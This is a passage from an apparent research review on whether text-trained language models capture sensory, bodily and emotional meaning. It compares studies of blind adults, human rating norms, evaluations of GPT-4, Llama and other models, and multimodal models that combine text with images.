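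Several later studies cited by Hauptman and colleagues found that large language models can reproduce people's judgements of which colours are alike. Other researchers have asked models similar questions about smell, taste and movement. A correlation can't show whether matching the arrangement of colours could connect the word *red* to red things, because that is a question about reference.

### What people born blind know about animals

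The philosopher John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He supposed that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might think *yellow* was the name of their texture. Researchers can check what language can teach by studying people who have been blind from birth, and colour is an especially good test because nobody can touch or hear it.

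Locke was too pessimistic about how much blind people can learn about colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, by Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), reviews earlier studies in which blind adults knew that orange and red are alike and differ from blue and green. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who knew that only eyes can perceive colour, that ideas have no colour, and that milk is white, grass is green and her dog was golden.

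Kim and colleagues considered two explanations for how blind people learn what animals look like. Blind people might remember what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are grey. If so, they should agree most with sighted people about features that are easy to put into words. Or they might infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who has never seen a robin but knows that it's a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers.

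The researchers tested 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Among other tasks, participants got the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The sighted people also described their piles, and the researchers scored how easily each feature goes into words. The score is higher when people use few words and choose the same ones. The agreement figures are correlations:

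| sorted by | blind group with sighted group | sighted individual with sighted group | blind individual with sighted group | ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, which was by far the easiest feature to describe, and most about shape, which was the hardest. Sighted participants consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

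The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred animals' appearance partly from how the animals are related. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Nearly everyone in both groups said pigeons have feathers, but half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When participants sorted animals by colour, the blind participants' piles correlated weakly with the animals' evolutionary relationships (0.21), while the sighted participants' piles had practically no correlation (0.03).

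This resembles the results for word vectors, which predict feathers and beaks much better than colours. Blind people had the same difficulty with hippos and polar bears, whose hides or colours can't be inferred from the kind of animal they are.

The results are weaker evidence against learning from descriptions than they look, because a feature can be easy to describe but rarely described. Kim and colleagues considered the possibility that people rarely mention animals' colours and knew of no evidence for it, but reporting bias gives a reason to expect it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in a letter about the study, used text corpora to argue that blind people can learn little about animals' typical colours from the way sighted people talk. If the letter is right, the blind participants may have sorted badly by colour because they had heard few descriptions, rather than because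 people don't learn from descriptions.

Touch may also have contributed to blind people's good results for shape and texture, since many have stroked a cat or handled a toy elephant. Locke himself allowed that a blind person who had felt other shapes could learn the shape of a statue from a description. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully rule out his explanation.

### Word statistics or reasoning?

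Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied to the study in another 2019 letter, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*. They argued that the statistics of word use predict much of what blind people know about how animals look. If so, a person could learn something about an animal's appearance from hearing which words go together, even if nobody described the animal. Griffin, Wahab and Newell had already proposed in *Distributional Learning of Appearance* (2013) that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts. In response to the letter, Kim and colleagues argued that blind people infer appearance from categories.

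The two explanations are hard to tell apart because word statistics carry a lot of information about categories. *Parrot* and *ostrich* have similar vectors partly because both are birds, so a learner relying on co-occurrence might pick out the giraffe as the odd shape, just as a learner reasoning about birds would. Both explanations therefore predict a correlation between word vectors and blind people's answers.

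The blind participants treated bats as similar to mammals in texture but to birds in shape. This rules out only the simplest statistical account, in which a single cosine represents the similarity of each pair of animals. Semantic projection can produce different rankings from one set of vectors, and Grand and colleagues used it to order the same animals by size and by danger.

Judgements about *why* things have their colours might separate the explanations more clearly. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two co-workers asked blind and sighted people about the colours of objects and how those colours vary. According to Hauptman and colleagues, from the same research group, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while all of the sighted ones did. Yet blind and sighted people agreed that two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. People can work this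 out from what the objects are for, because a stop sign has to be recognisable, whereas a car does its job in any colour.

Results for colour facts vary between studies. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Andrew Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the same foods into groups. So a blind person may know that a lemon is yellow without using that fact to group lemons with bananas.

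Hauptman and colleagues directly tested whether people and a language model can infer an object's colouring from its purpose. They drew up 30 pairs of man-made objects with similar shapes. In each pair, having many colours helps one object do its job but makes no difference to the other or gets in its way. One pair was a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit candies and mild painkillers. Nineteen adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and the text-only version of GPT-4 estimated how many colours each object would have.

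Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and the size of the effect was statistically the same. A separate group of sighted people had rated how much having many colours would help each object's function, and those ratings correlated almost equally well with the guesses of sighted (0.84) and blind (0.82) participants. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful.

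This fits the idea that blind people reason from what a maker intended, but it doesn't rule out learning from word statistics. Fairy tale books and fruit candies are familiar things that people often call colourful. Participants might also have thought of their explanations only after making their judgements. A stronger test would use newly invented objects, for which nobody could have learned any associations.

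### Blind people and language models compared

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a text-only model to a person born blind, who learns from language how animals look but learns colour least well. They argue that text contains the relations between words, while the content of a word such as *red* comes from the senses. A model without senses therefore has to infer that content from the word's neighbours.

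The comparison works for the models of 2020 and 2021, which were poor at naming the colours of things, but it is misleading for current ones. GPT-4 can name the colour of an axolotl, while many blind people in the 2021 study did not call a banana yellow. One likely reason is that models take in far more language than people do. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is a thousand to a hundred thousand times less than the training text of a large language model. A given blind person will probably never come across a fact that appears once in a billion words, but it will appear many times in a model's training data.

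For the number-of-colours experiment, the first column below shows the average correlation between an individual and a reference (another group of sighted people or GPT-4) over all 60 objects. The second shows how well two groups' averages agreed on the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours a fairy tale book has than a manual. The two columns were calculated differently, so only figures in the same column can meaningfully be compared.

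| | all objects | differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| sighted and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, as people did, but it agreed less with people than people agreed with one another. It also made some odd guesses, such as giving scrapbooking tape far too many colours. Its correlation with blind people (0.60) was statistically significant, but its correlation with sighted people (0.23) was not. This might mean blind people and GPT-4 rely on similar evidence, since neither has seen the objects. With only 30 pairs, though, the gap between the two correlations is uncertain, and GPT-4 is no longer a current model.

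GPT-4's explanations are a poor guide to how it arrived at its answers. When asked about instruction manuals, it began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It has never seen a manual, and the phrase presumably comes from the sighted people who wrote its training text. A blind person who reported having seen many manuals would be lying or joking, but a model trained to continue text can produce the same sentence without intending either.

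Blind people also learn in ways that a text-only model can't, such as by handling objects, hearing animals move and using tools. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people represented words with silent gestures and listed features of the things the words name. The two groups shared a lot of knowledge. Blind people produced relatively fewer gestures for animals and for objects too big or distant to handle, but not for objects that people use with their hands. The groups differed most overall on animals. For *banana*, members of both groups might begin by miming peeling it, which a text-only model can describe but has never done.

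Blind people also learn from conversations, where Grice's maxim favours telling them facts that an author writing for sighted readers would leave out. A parent has good reason to tell a blind child that bananas are yellow, because the child can't see it, and the child can also ask questions. Most of a language model's training text was written for other readers, although developers add some teaching when they train models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

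Blindness may even change how a person uses language. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, reanalysed an experiment in which early-blind and sighted people heard strings of sounds and decided whether each was a word. They found that the closeness of a word's nearest neighbours in a distributional model affected the two groups' decisions differently. If blind people use word statistics differently, then even their knowledge of colour, which touch and hearing can't supply, shows what a person can learn from language but doesn't show what a model would learn from the same words.

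## Do large language models still miss sensory, bodily and emotional meaning?

People learn about more than colour through their bodies. They know that chilli burns the mouth, that kicking uses the legs and that funerals are sad. Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words for associations like these, and researchers use the ratings to test whether models trained on text have them too.

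Most of the ratings measure how strongly a word is connected with a kind of experience, not what the experience is like. A top taste rating for *lemon* does not indicate whether lemons are sour or sweet, so a model could match the ratings perfectly and still get the flavour wrong.

### Sixty-five kinds of experience

In 2016 Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published ratings of 535 English words on 65 attributes chosen to match functional divisions in the human brain, including colour, pain, music, fear and whether a thing causes something else to happen. In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018, expanded in 2020), Utsumi tried to predict these ratings from word vectors taken from word2vec, GloVe and a compressed PPMI table. Utsumi trained a small neural network to turn a word's 300-number vector into its 65 ratings, testing it on each word after training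 it on all the others.

The best combination predicted ratings that had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the actual ones. It used word2vec vectors trained on 560 million words of contemporary American English, which did better than vectors trained on a Wikipedia corpus more than three times the size. Attributes to do with social life, thinking, causes and attention were the easiest to predict, with correlations above 0.7. Most attributes of the senses, movement, space and time were harder, but shape, pattern, texture and sound did about as well as the abstract attributes.

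Emotional attributes such as *happy* and *angry* did worse than social ones. Utsumi found this surprising, because programs that classify texts as positive or negative work well, and suggested that people learn emotional meaning more from feeling emotions than from language. The result may also reflect the long-standing difficulty that models trained on text have in telling opposites such as *happy* and *sad* apart.

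As Utsumi pointed out, the ratings record how salient an attribute is, but often not its value. The good result for shape therefore shows that vectors carry information about whether shape matters to a concept, but not that they distinguish round things from long ones.

Later work used the Lancaster norms, in which 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words. The ratings cover five parts of the body and six senses, including interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body, such as hunger. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, predicted these ratings for some 34,000 words and phrases. With word2vec vectors, the average squared error was 0.016, about 43 per cent lower than the 0.028 that resulted from giving every word the average rating. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*,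 collected similar ratings in Mandarin and predicted them from vectors trained only on text. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.62.

The two studies seem to disagree about taste. Gupta and colleagues had their smallest errors on taste and smell and concluded that word statistics capture both well. In the Chinese study, taste had the lowest correlation (0.39) and vision the highest (0.78). The results probably differ because most words have nothing to do with taste. More than 80 per cent of the Chinese words had taste and smell ratings below 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, so a program that predicts a low rating for every word makes small errors. It will still rank the words poorly, because so many have ratings near zero. Small errors on taste are therefore weak evidence that text conveys it well.

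### A sweater full of leaves

Ratings leave out much of what people know about using their bodies. Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson tested this knowledge in 2000 with short stories about makeshift tools. In one, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with either leaves or water. People know at once that only the leaves would work, but a co-occurrence model could not distinguish the two versions.

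An affordance is a use that a thing's physical properties make possible, such as what the camper can do with the sweater. Few people have written about stuffing sweaters with leaves, so a model can't rely on which words usually occur together. It has to combine facts about leaves, water, wool and heads. Glenberg and Robertson took the result as evidence that people draw on bodily experience to understand such sentences.

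Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in 2022. Only GPT-3, the largest, was sensitive to the difference between workable and unworkable actions, and it accounted for only about a third of the effect on people's judgements. Any current large language model can explain why a sweater full of water makes a bad pillow, but that example has been in print since 2000, so a fair test would need new ones. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) summarize this research as showing that models trained only on text have a surprising degree of social and physical knowledge but typically do worse than people on the same tasks.

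### Four models and 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) state their finding in their title, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared human ratings with those of two models trained on text (GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM) and two trained on text and images (GPT-4 and Google's Gemini).

The researchers took seven scales from the Glasgow norms, for which 829 people had rated 5,553 words: valence (how good or bad), arousal (how exciting or calming), dominance (how much in control the word makes one feel), size, gender, concreteness and imageability (how easy a thing is to imagine). The other eleven scales were the senses and body parts of the Lancaster norms. The two sets of norms share 4,442 words. Each model rated the words four times, following instructions as close as possible to those that people had received. The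 researchers had to change one thing because, when they asked how strongly a model experienced a word by smelling or moving, it replied that it had no body. They asked instead how strongly *human beings* experience it.

For each scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. These are the numbers of scales on which they found no evidence that the model fell short:

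| | training data | seven non-sensorimotor scales | six senses | five body parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| all four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

This standard is easier to meet than it looks. If each person's ratings mix common opinion with personal quirks, and two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.36, then each person's correlation with the common opinion is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. A model that reproduced the common opinion perfectly would therefore have a correlation of 0.6 with each person. A model whose correlation with the common opinion was only 0.6 would have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each person, the same as between two people, and would meet the standard. GPT-4's valence ratings agreed with individual people's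 ratings more than those people's ratings agreed with one another. This means that its ratings were close to the average, not that it is better than people at judging valence.

The failures on the senses and body parts are more striking because the standard is lenient. The samples for these scales were also small (105 pairs of people for each sense, compared with 22,730 for each Glasgow scale), which makes it harder to detect that a model falls short.

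The researchers also tested whether models and people place the same words close together. *Pasta* and *roses* both have a smell, but *pasta* is closer to *noodles* when taste and appearance are included. For each group of scales, they treated a word's ratings as a vector, measured the distances between all pairs of words, and correlated a model's distances with a person's. The two OpenAI models' correlations were about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, and 0.21 lower for the body parts. The two Google models' correlations were more than 0.2 lower for both. By this measure, the steady decline from abstract scales to senses to movement that Xu and colleagues describe holds for only one of the two families of models.

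Large language models didn't have the trouble with emotion that Utsumi's word vectors had. GPT-3.5's valence ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings, and GPT-4's had 0.93. For arousal, the correlation was 0.64 for both models. A text-only model may lack something when it comes to feelings, but it can predict very well which words people find pleasant.

The models did worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest either that people seldom describe movements in words or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Trott and Bergen offer another possibility, that people agree less about actions. They had people rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, so that *market* could be a fish market or a stock market. The average correlation between one person's ratings and the rest was about 0.47 for actions and 0.64 for perception. GPT-4's ratings correlated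 with the human averages at 0.45 to 0.75, and these correlations were also lower for actions. Disagreement among people would explain low correlations like these, but it is not enough to explain the 18 failures out of 20 in the table, because those models were judged against how well people agree with each other, which is a lower standard when people disagree more.

### Did images make the difference?

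GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on senses and body parts, and it was one of the two models trained on images. Xu and colleagues therefore asked whether images were responsible. For each of the 18 scales, they calculated how much closer GPT-4 came to people than GPT-3.5 did, and how strongly people's ratings on that scale correlate with their ratings for vision. The correlation with vision is 0.69 for imageability, for example, but only 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 gained more on scales more closely linked to vision, and this relationship accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the gains (R² = 0.70). The researchers concluded that visual input was a major factor in GPT-4's improvement.

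The R² of 0.70 applies only to differences in how much the scales improved, and excludes any improvement common to all 18. It is also based on only 18 points, one of which is vision itself, whose correlation with vision is 1 by definition. The same calculation for Gemini's gains over PaLM gave an R² of 0.26.

An explanation that relies on images also does not easily account for the gaps between model and human agreement on individual scales. In the table below, a gap of 1 means that agreement among people is one standard deviation higher than agreement between the model and people, and a negative gap means that it is lower.

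| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imageability | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| vision | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the gap for taste nearly vanished, shrinking more than the gap for vision. These gaps are in a different unit from the gains in the regression, so the two results don't strictly conflict. It's hard to see how pictures, except perhaps pictures of food, would teach a model which words people connect with taste. Gemini had trained on photographs, charts and videos, but its gap for vision barely changed.

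GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways besides training on images, including their size and how OpenAI refined them, and the company has published few of the details. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of visual training.

Text-only models can also improve mostly on sensory meaning just by getting larger. In *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. For Llama 3.1, a family of text-only models, the correlation with human ratings on sensory dimensions rose from −0.16 at 8 billion parameters to 0.73 at 70 billion. On emotion and other inner states, the correlation barely changed (0.74 and 0.75).

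Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, performed comparably to GPT-4, and cite this as further evidence that language models have trouble with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text, so if it matches GPT-4, a model can reach GPT-4's level of performance without training on images.

Raja Marjieh and colleagues had reported something similar in 2024. They described pairs of sensory stimuli in text and asked GPT models to judge how alike each pair was. The stimuli covered pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and musical timbre, and the models' answers correlated with people's in all six cases. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the answers, much as others had found for colour words, and the spiral that describes how people hear pitch, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4's training on images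 brought no particular advantage for colour. The similarity judgements come closer to the content of experience than the Lancaster ratings do, because they concern how one taste or tone compares with another, not just whether taste is relevant.

### Training a model on the ratings

A model might give poor sensory ratings because it lacks the information, or because it doesn't use the scale the way people do. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one particular task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words, with one question for each word and scale, and then tested it on 1,572 other words.

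Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the model's arrangement of the words and the human arrangement from 0.19 to 0.72. On seven of the eleven scales, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose above 0.8. The correlation for taste rose less, from 0.36 to 0.56, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the taste ratings being mostly near zero.

Fine-tuning on Dutch sensory ratings raised the English score to 0.58 and also improved ratings of movement, even though that version of the model had not trained on them. A third version, trained instead on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception, improved much less, and on five of the eleven scales it did no better than the original model.

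The fine-tuned model gave *shouter* high ratings for hearing and for actions of the mouth, as people do. If *shouter* was not among the 2,358 rated words used in fine-tuning, the model must already have had information about the word, and fine-tuning taught it to turn that information into ratings. Utsumi, Gupta and Chen did the same with word vectors when they fitted a program to human ratings. This may be why those old vectors agree so well with human ratings compared with language models that had no training on the task. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although the model can take images as input. Chen and colleagues got 0.78 for vision from plain Chinese word vectors.

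Wu and colleagues describe the outcome as a shift towards "more embodied, grounded patterns", which goes beyond what they tested. The fine-tuned model had learned to predict people's ratings of words, and it had no more contact with noise or lemons than before. The poor transfer from the multiple-choice questions also suggests that fine-tuning mostly teaches a way of answering rather than general knowledge of perception. To settle this, researchers would need to test the reverse, whether a model trained on ratings gets better at questions about how things feel and sound.

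### Concepts from prediction alone

Some researchers think models can learn nearly all of meaning from text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared GPT-4 with PaLM) argue in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) that human-like concepts arise from learning to predict words, with no experience of the world. They used only base models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text and get no further training from human feedback, so their work is one of the cleanest tests of what models can learn from text alone.

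The method works like a dictionary in reverse. The researchers gave the model a few descriptions, each followed by the matching word, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the model's internal representation just before it was due to produce *moon*. Starting from a description avoids the ambiguity of words like *bat*, which have several meanings. Given 24 examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced the right word 89 per cent of the time.

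The researchers then compared these representations with human judgements. On the similarity test SimLex-999, the correlation with human ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for fastText word vectors. On the 52 pairings of category and feature that Grand and colleagues had tested, such as animals by size, the median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 were above 0.5. The median for Grand's method, using GloVe vectors, was 0.47. People can see or feel features such as size and wetness, so this result covers some of what the Lancaster ratings leave out.

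The agreement was weaker when people judged pictures. In one dataset, people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. Llama 3's representations led to the same choice 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and because people disagree with each other, the highest score anyone could expect was about 68 per cent. Llama covered a little over half of the distance from guessing to that ceiling, and fastText covered less than a third. Llama did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the dimensions behind the human choices from Llama's representations, the largest gaps were also in colour, followed by texture and shape.

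They found something similar in the brain. The model's representations could predict part of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the same objects, mostly in the higher visual areas, which respond to kinds of things such as faces and places. A set of numbers based on people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity in the early visual areas, which deal with simpler visual information. Xu, Zhang and colleagues concede that such information may be inefficient to learn from language, or missing from it.

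The results of the two 2025 papers are compatible, although their titles seem to contradict each other. A base model can rank animals by size but lack fine detail about how their coats look. A chat model can correctly report that people smell roses and still use a five-point scale differently from the people who filled in the Lancaster survey. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did not test smell, taste or movement, so their evidence for human-like concepts is strongest for the kinds of knowledge that text had already seemed to convey well.

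### What comes to mind, and what a model says when asked

Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger difference between models and people by letting the models answer freely. They studied how models deal with abstract words such as *justice*, which don't refer to anything in particular that people can see or touch. Many psychologists think people understand these words partly through the situations, feelings and people they associate with them.

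The researchers repeated a German study in which people had listed four things that came to mind for each of 296 abstract nouns. They gave English translations of 293 of the nouns to 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories. For *sympathy*, *hug* is sensorimotor, *friends* is social, *joy* is an internal state and *sun* is a verbal association, a word linked to *sympathy* that doesn't describe it.

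| share of answers | internal states | verbal associations |
|---|---|---|
| people | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% |

People named feelings, wishes and thoughts two to four times as often as the models did. The models tended to give words merely associated with the noun.

To measure agreement noun by noun, the researchers calculated the share of each noun's answers that fell into each of the four categories, correlated the human and model shares across the 293 nouns, and averaged the four correlations. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375. The estimated ceiling, the correlation expected between two separate groups of people, was 0.974. Larger models were no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

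The human ceiling of 0.974 is probably too high for a fair comparison. Ten Germans gave answers for each noun, and one research team sorted them all. The models worked from English translations, and a different judge sorted their answers. Two of the researchers who sorted a sample of the models' answers by hand agreed with each other only 69 per cent of the time, so differences in sorting would keep even a perfectly human-like model well below the ceiling. Using a single judge for all the models may also have made them look more alike. But Chlapanis and colleagues found that their own hand-sorting changed the scores by only about 0.01. They also repeated the test with an English-language study in which people gave clues to help a partner guess a word. The result was similar, with the models scoring at best 0.37 for abstract words against a ceiling of 0.92, so translation and sorting can't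 explain the whole gap.

The figures from the second study cast doubt on the researchers' claim that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. The models scored higher on concrete words, between 0.36 and 0.53, but the ceiling was again 0.92. So models also list different properties from people for ordinary objects, though the difference is smaller.

The gap narrowed considerably when the same 21 models rated nouns on named dimensions, by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average correlation with people of 0.76, about 0.1 below the ceiling of 0.87. Chlapanis and colleagues compared the two tasks on the 93 nouns and three categories common to both, and found that the models averaged 78 per cent of the ceiling in rating and 32 per cent in listing. Movement was again the exception, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching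 a correlation of only 0.12 on the one dimension that concerned it. Larger models did not reliably do better.

A rating question names the dimension, so the model only has to judge how relevant it is. In free listing, the respondent chooses the dimensions, so the answers depend on which associations come first and on what the respondent takes the task to be. Even people's lists are a poor record of what they know, as the missing mouths in the CSLB norms showed. Similarly, a model that lists *court* and *scales* for *justice* but leaves out anger may still have learned that injustice makes people angry, and the ratings suggest that it has.

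Changing the prompt helped little. When the models were asked for 8 or 12 properties instead of 4, the share describing internal states was still about half the human share or less. Telling them to recall personal experiences of the thing made their answers match people's less well. Telling them to write whatever an ordinary person would think of first raised Claude Opus 4.6's match with people from 0.27 to 0.34 but did not improve GPT-5.4's.

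Part of the habit comes from the way developers turn a base model into an assistant. Chlapanis and colleagues could compare the two versions on the same prompt in two cases, and the base model was closer to people in both. The base version of a small Gemma model from Google scored 0.41, against 0.37 for the assistant version, and the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba scored 0.45, against 0.36. The base models also named more internal states. They were still far from matching people, and they needed three worked examples, which may have influenced what they listed.

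The researchers also looked inside two Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into many simpler features. Some features responded to words in proportion to people's ratings for emotion, social life or the senses, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for most dimensions. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to pick the best feature for each dimension and to score it. But when they turned up the feature for internal states, the share of internal states in the model's answers rose by 9 percentage points, so the model had the information but normally made little use of it when listing.

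Whether this matters depends on what counts as knowing a word's meaning. If knowing what *grief* means is being able to say, when asked, how it feels and what causes it, models do well. Some psychologists hold that the feelings are part of the concept and come to mind whenever a person thinks of it. If they are right, the lists are the better evidence, though neither task tests whether a model feels anything.

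### Fewer models to test

This report is about models trained only on text, but most leading models no longer learn from text alone. Developers add image input because people want to show the models photographs, documents and screenshots. Chlapanis and colleagues point out that these models have no otherwise identical text-only versions, so nobody outside the companies can measure what the images added.

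The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between Qwen3, which takes only text, and Qwen3-VL, which also takes images. In the rating task, the text-only version was closer to people at both sizes tested (0.51 against 0.46 at 4 billion parameters, and 0.70 against 0.52 at 8 billion). At the larger size, its correlation on the sensory dimensions was 0.81, against 0.30 for the version with images. The text-only version was also slightly ahead in free listing. The two versions may differ in other parts of their training, so these results don't show that images do harm. They do show that a fairly small model without images can rate sensory words about as well as the leading models, since GPT-5.4, which takes images, scored 0.85.

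Xu and colleagues note that people who correct or rank a model's answers draw on what they have seen and felt, so even a model that has never processed an image has had some help from their experience. Xu and colleagues expect this effect to be small. The Lancaster and Glasgow ratings are also public and may be in the training data. Chen and colleagues chose old-fashioned word vectors to avoid both images and this kind of contamination. However, when such a simple model fails, the failure may reflect the limits of the model rather than those of the text.

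## Does learning from images as well as text fill the gap?

The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 could not show what images add, because the models differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of images, researchers mostly use smaller models. They build one from text, one from images or a stand-in for them, and sometimes one from both, then give them all the same test.

### Text and lists of features

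The earliest of these models used feature norms instead of pictures. In *Integrating Experiential and Distributional Data to Learn Semantic Representations*, Andrews, Vigliocco and Vinson (2009) proposed that people learn meanings from an optimal statistical combination of experiential data, which come through the senses, and distributional data, which come from the patterns of words in speech and writing.

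*Evaluating the Contribution of Intra-Linguistic and Extra-Linguistic Data* (2007), by the same team, describes an earlier version of the model. That version learned from 2,245 short passages from the British National Corpus and, as a substitute for experience, from features that people had listed for 456 words. The model assumes that a limited number of hidden components produced all this data. Each component pairs a group of words that occur in the same passages with a group of features that belong to the same things. One learned component paired the words *run*, *team* and *race* with the features *fast*, *leg* and *move*.

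The words that each version placed closest to *ankle* show the effect. With text alone, they included *injury*, *squad* and *coach*, presumably because the passages mentioned ankles mostly in sports reports. With features alone, they were mostly other body parts, such as *elbow*, *knee* and *toe*. The combined model put the body parts first, followed by *leg*, *injury* and *broken*.

The researchers also built a control model that had both kinds of data but learned a separate set of components from each. They tested all the models on priming, people's tendency to recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. The correlation between a model's predictions and the size of the speed-up was 0.39 for the combined model, 0.31 for features alone, 0.29 for text alone and 0.22 for the control. The control had the same data as the combined model, so the gain came from learning the two sources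 together and not just from having more data.

Silberer and Lapata (2012), in *Grounded Models of Semantic Representation*, retested the 2009 model with 100 million words of text and the McRae norms. They compared it with a simpler model by Brendan Johns and Michael Jones, which places a word's text vector and its feature vector side by side to make one longer vector, and with a method that looks for patterns common to both sources. These are the correlations with how often people named one word in response to another, for 520 pairs of words:

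| | text only | features only | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned together (Andrews and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| patterns in common | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| side by side (Johns and Jones) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Placing the vectors side by side added almost nothing over the features alone. All the scores were far below the researchers' estimated ceiling of 0.91. They fell further on a set of 20,556 pairs, where the best model scored 0.15. Nobody had collected norms for most of the words in that set, so the models had to guess their features.

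Feature norms are an odd substitute for experience because they consist of words. Bruni, Tran and Baroni raised this objection in *Multimodal Distributional Semantics* (2014) and added that norms cover only a few hundred concepts.

### Counting what appears in pictures

Bruni and his co-workers used photographs instead. Their program reduced each image to a collection of small visual units, called visual words, from a fixed vocabulary. It then counted how often each unit occurred in the images that went with *banana*, just as an ordinary distributional model counts the words that occur near *banana*. In effect, this adds columns to the co-occurrence table. The idea goes back at least to 1997, when the inventors of latent semantic analysis speculated that adding columns for pictures could teach a program that *rabbit* and *hare* go with pictures of rabbits.

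Vectors built from both text and images consistently did better than text-only vectors at predicting how related people consider two words and at sorting nouns into categories. But text-only vectors were already fairly good at both tasks, so the improvement doesn't show that the images supplied information missing from text. A 2012 study by the same group is more direct evidence because it found that vectors from images capture colour better than vectors from text.

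Emerson objects to the simplest way of combining images and text, which is to put an image vector next to a text vector. In this literature, grounding means connecting language to the world, including perception and movement. Putting the vectors side by side grounds the image half but leaves the text half as it was. Emerson's example is a 2011 model from Bruni and Baroni's group, described in *Distributional semantics from text and images*.

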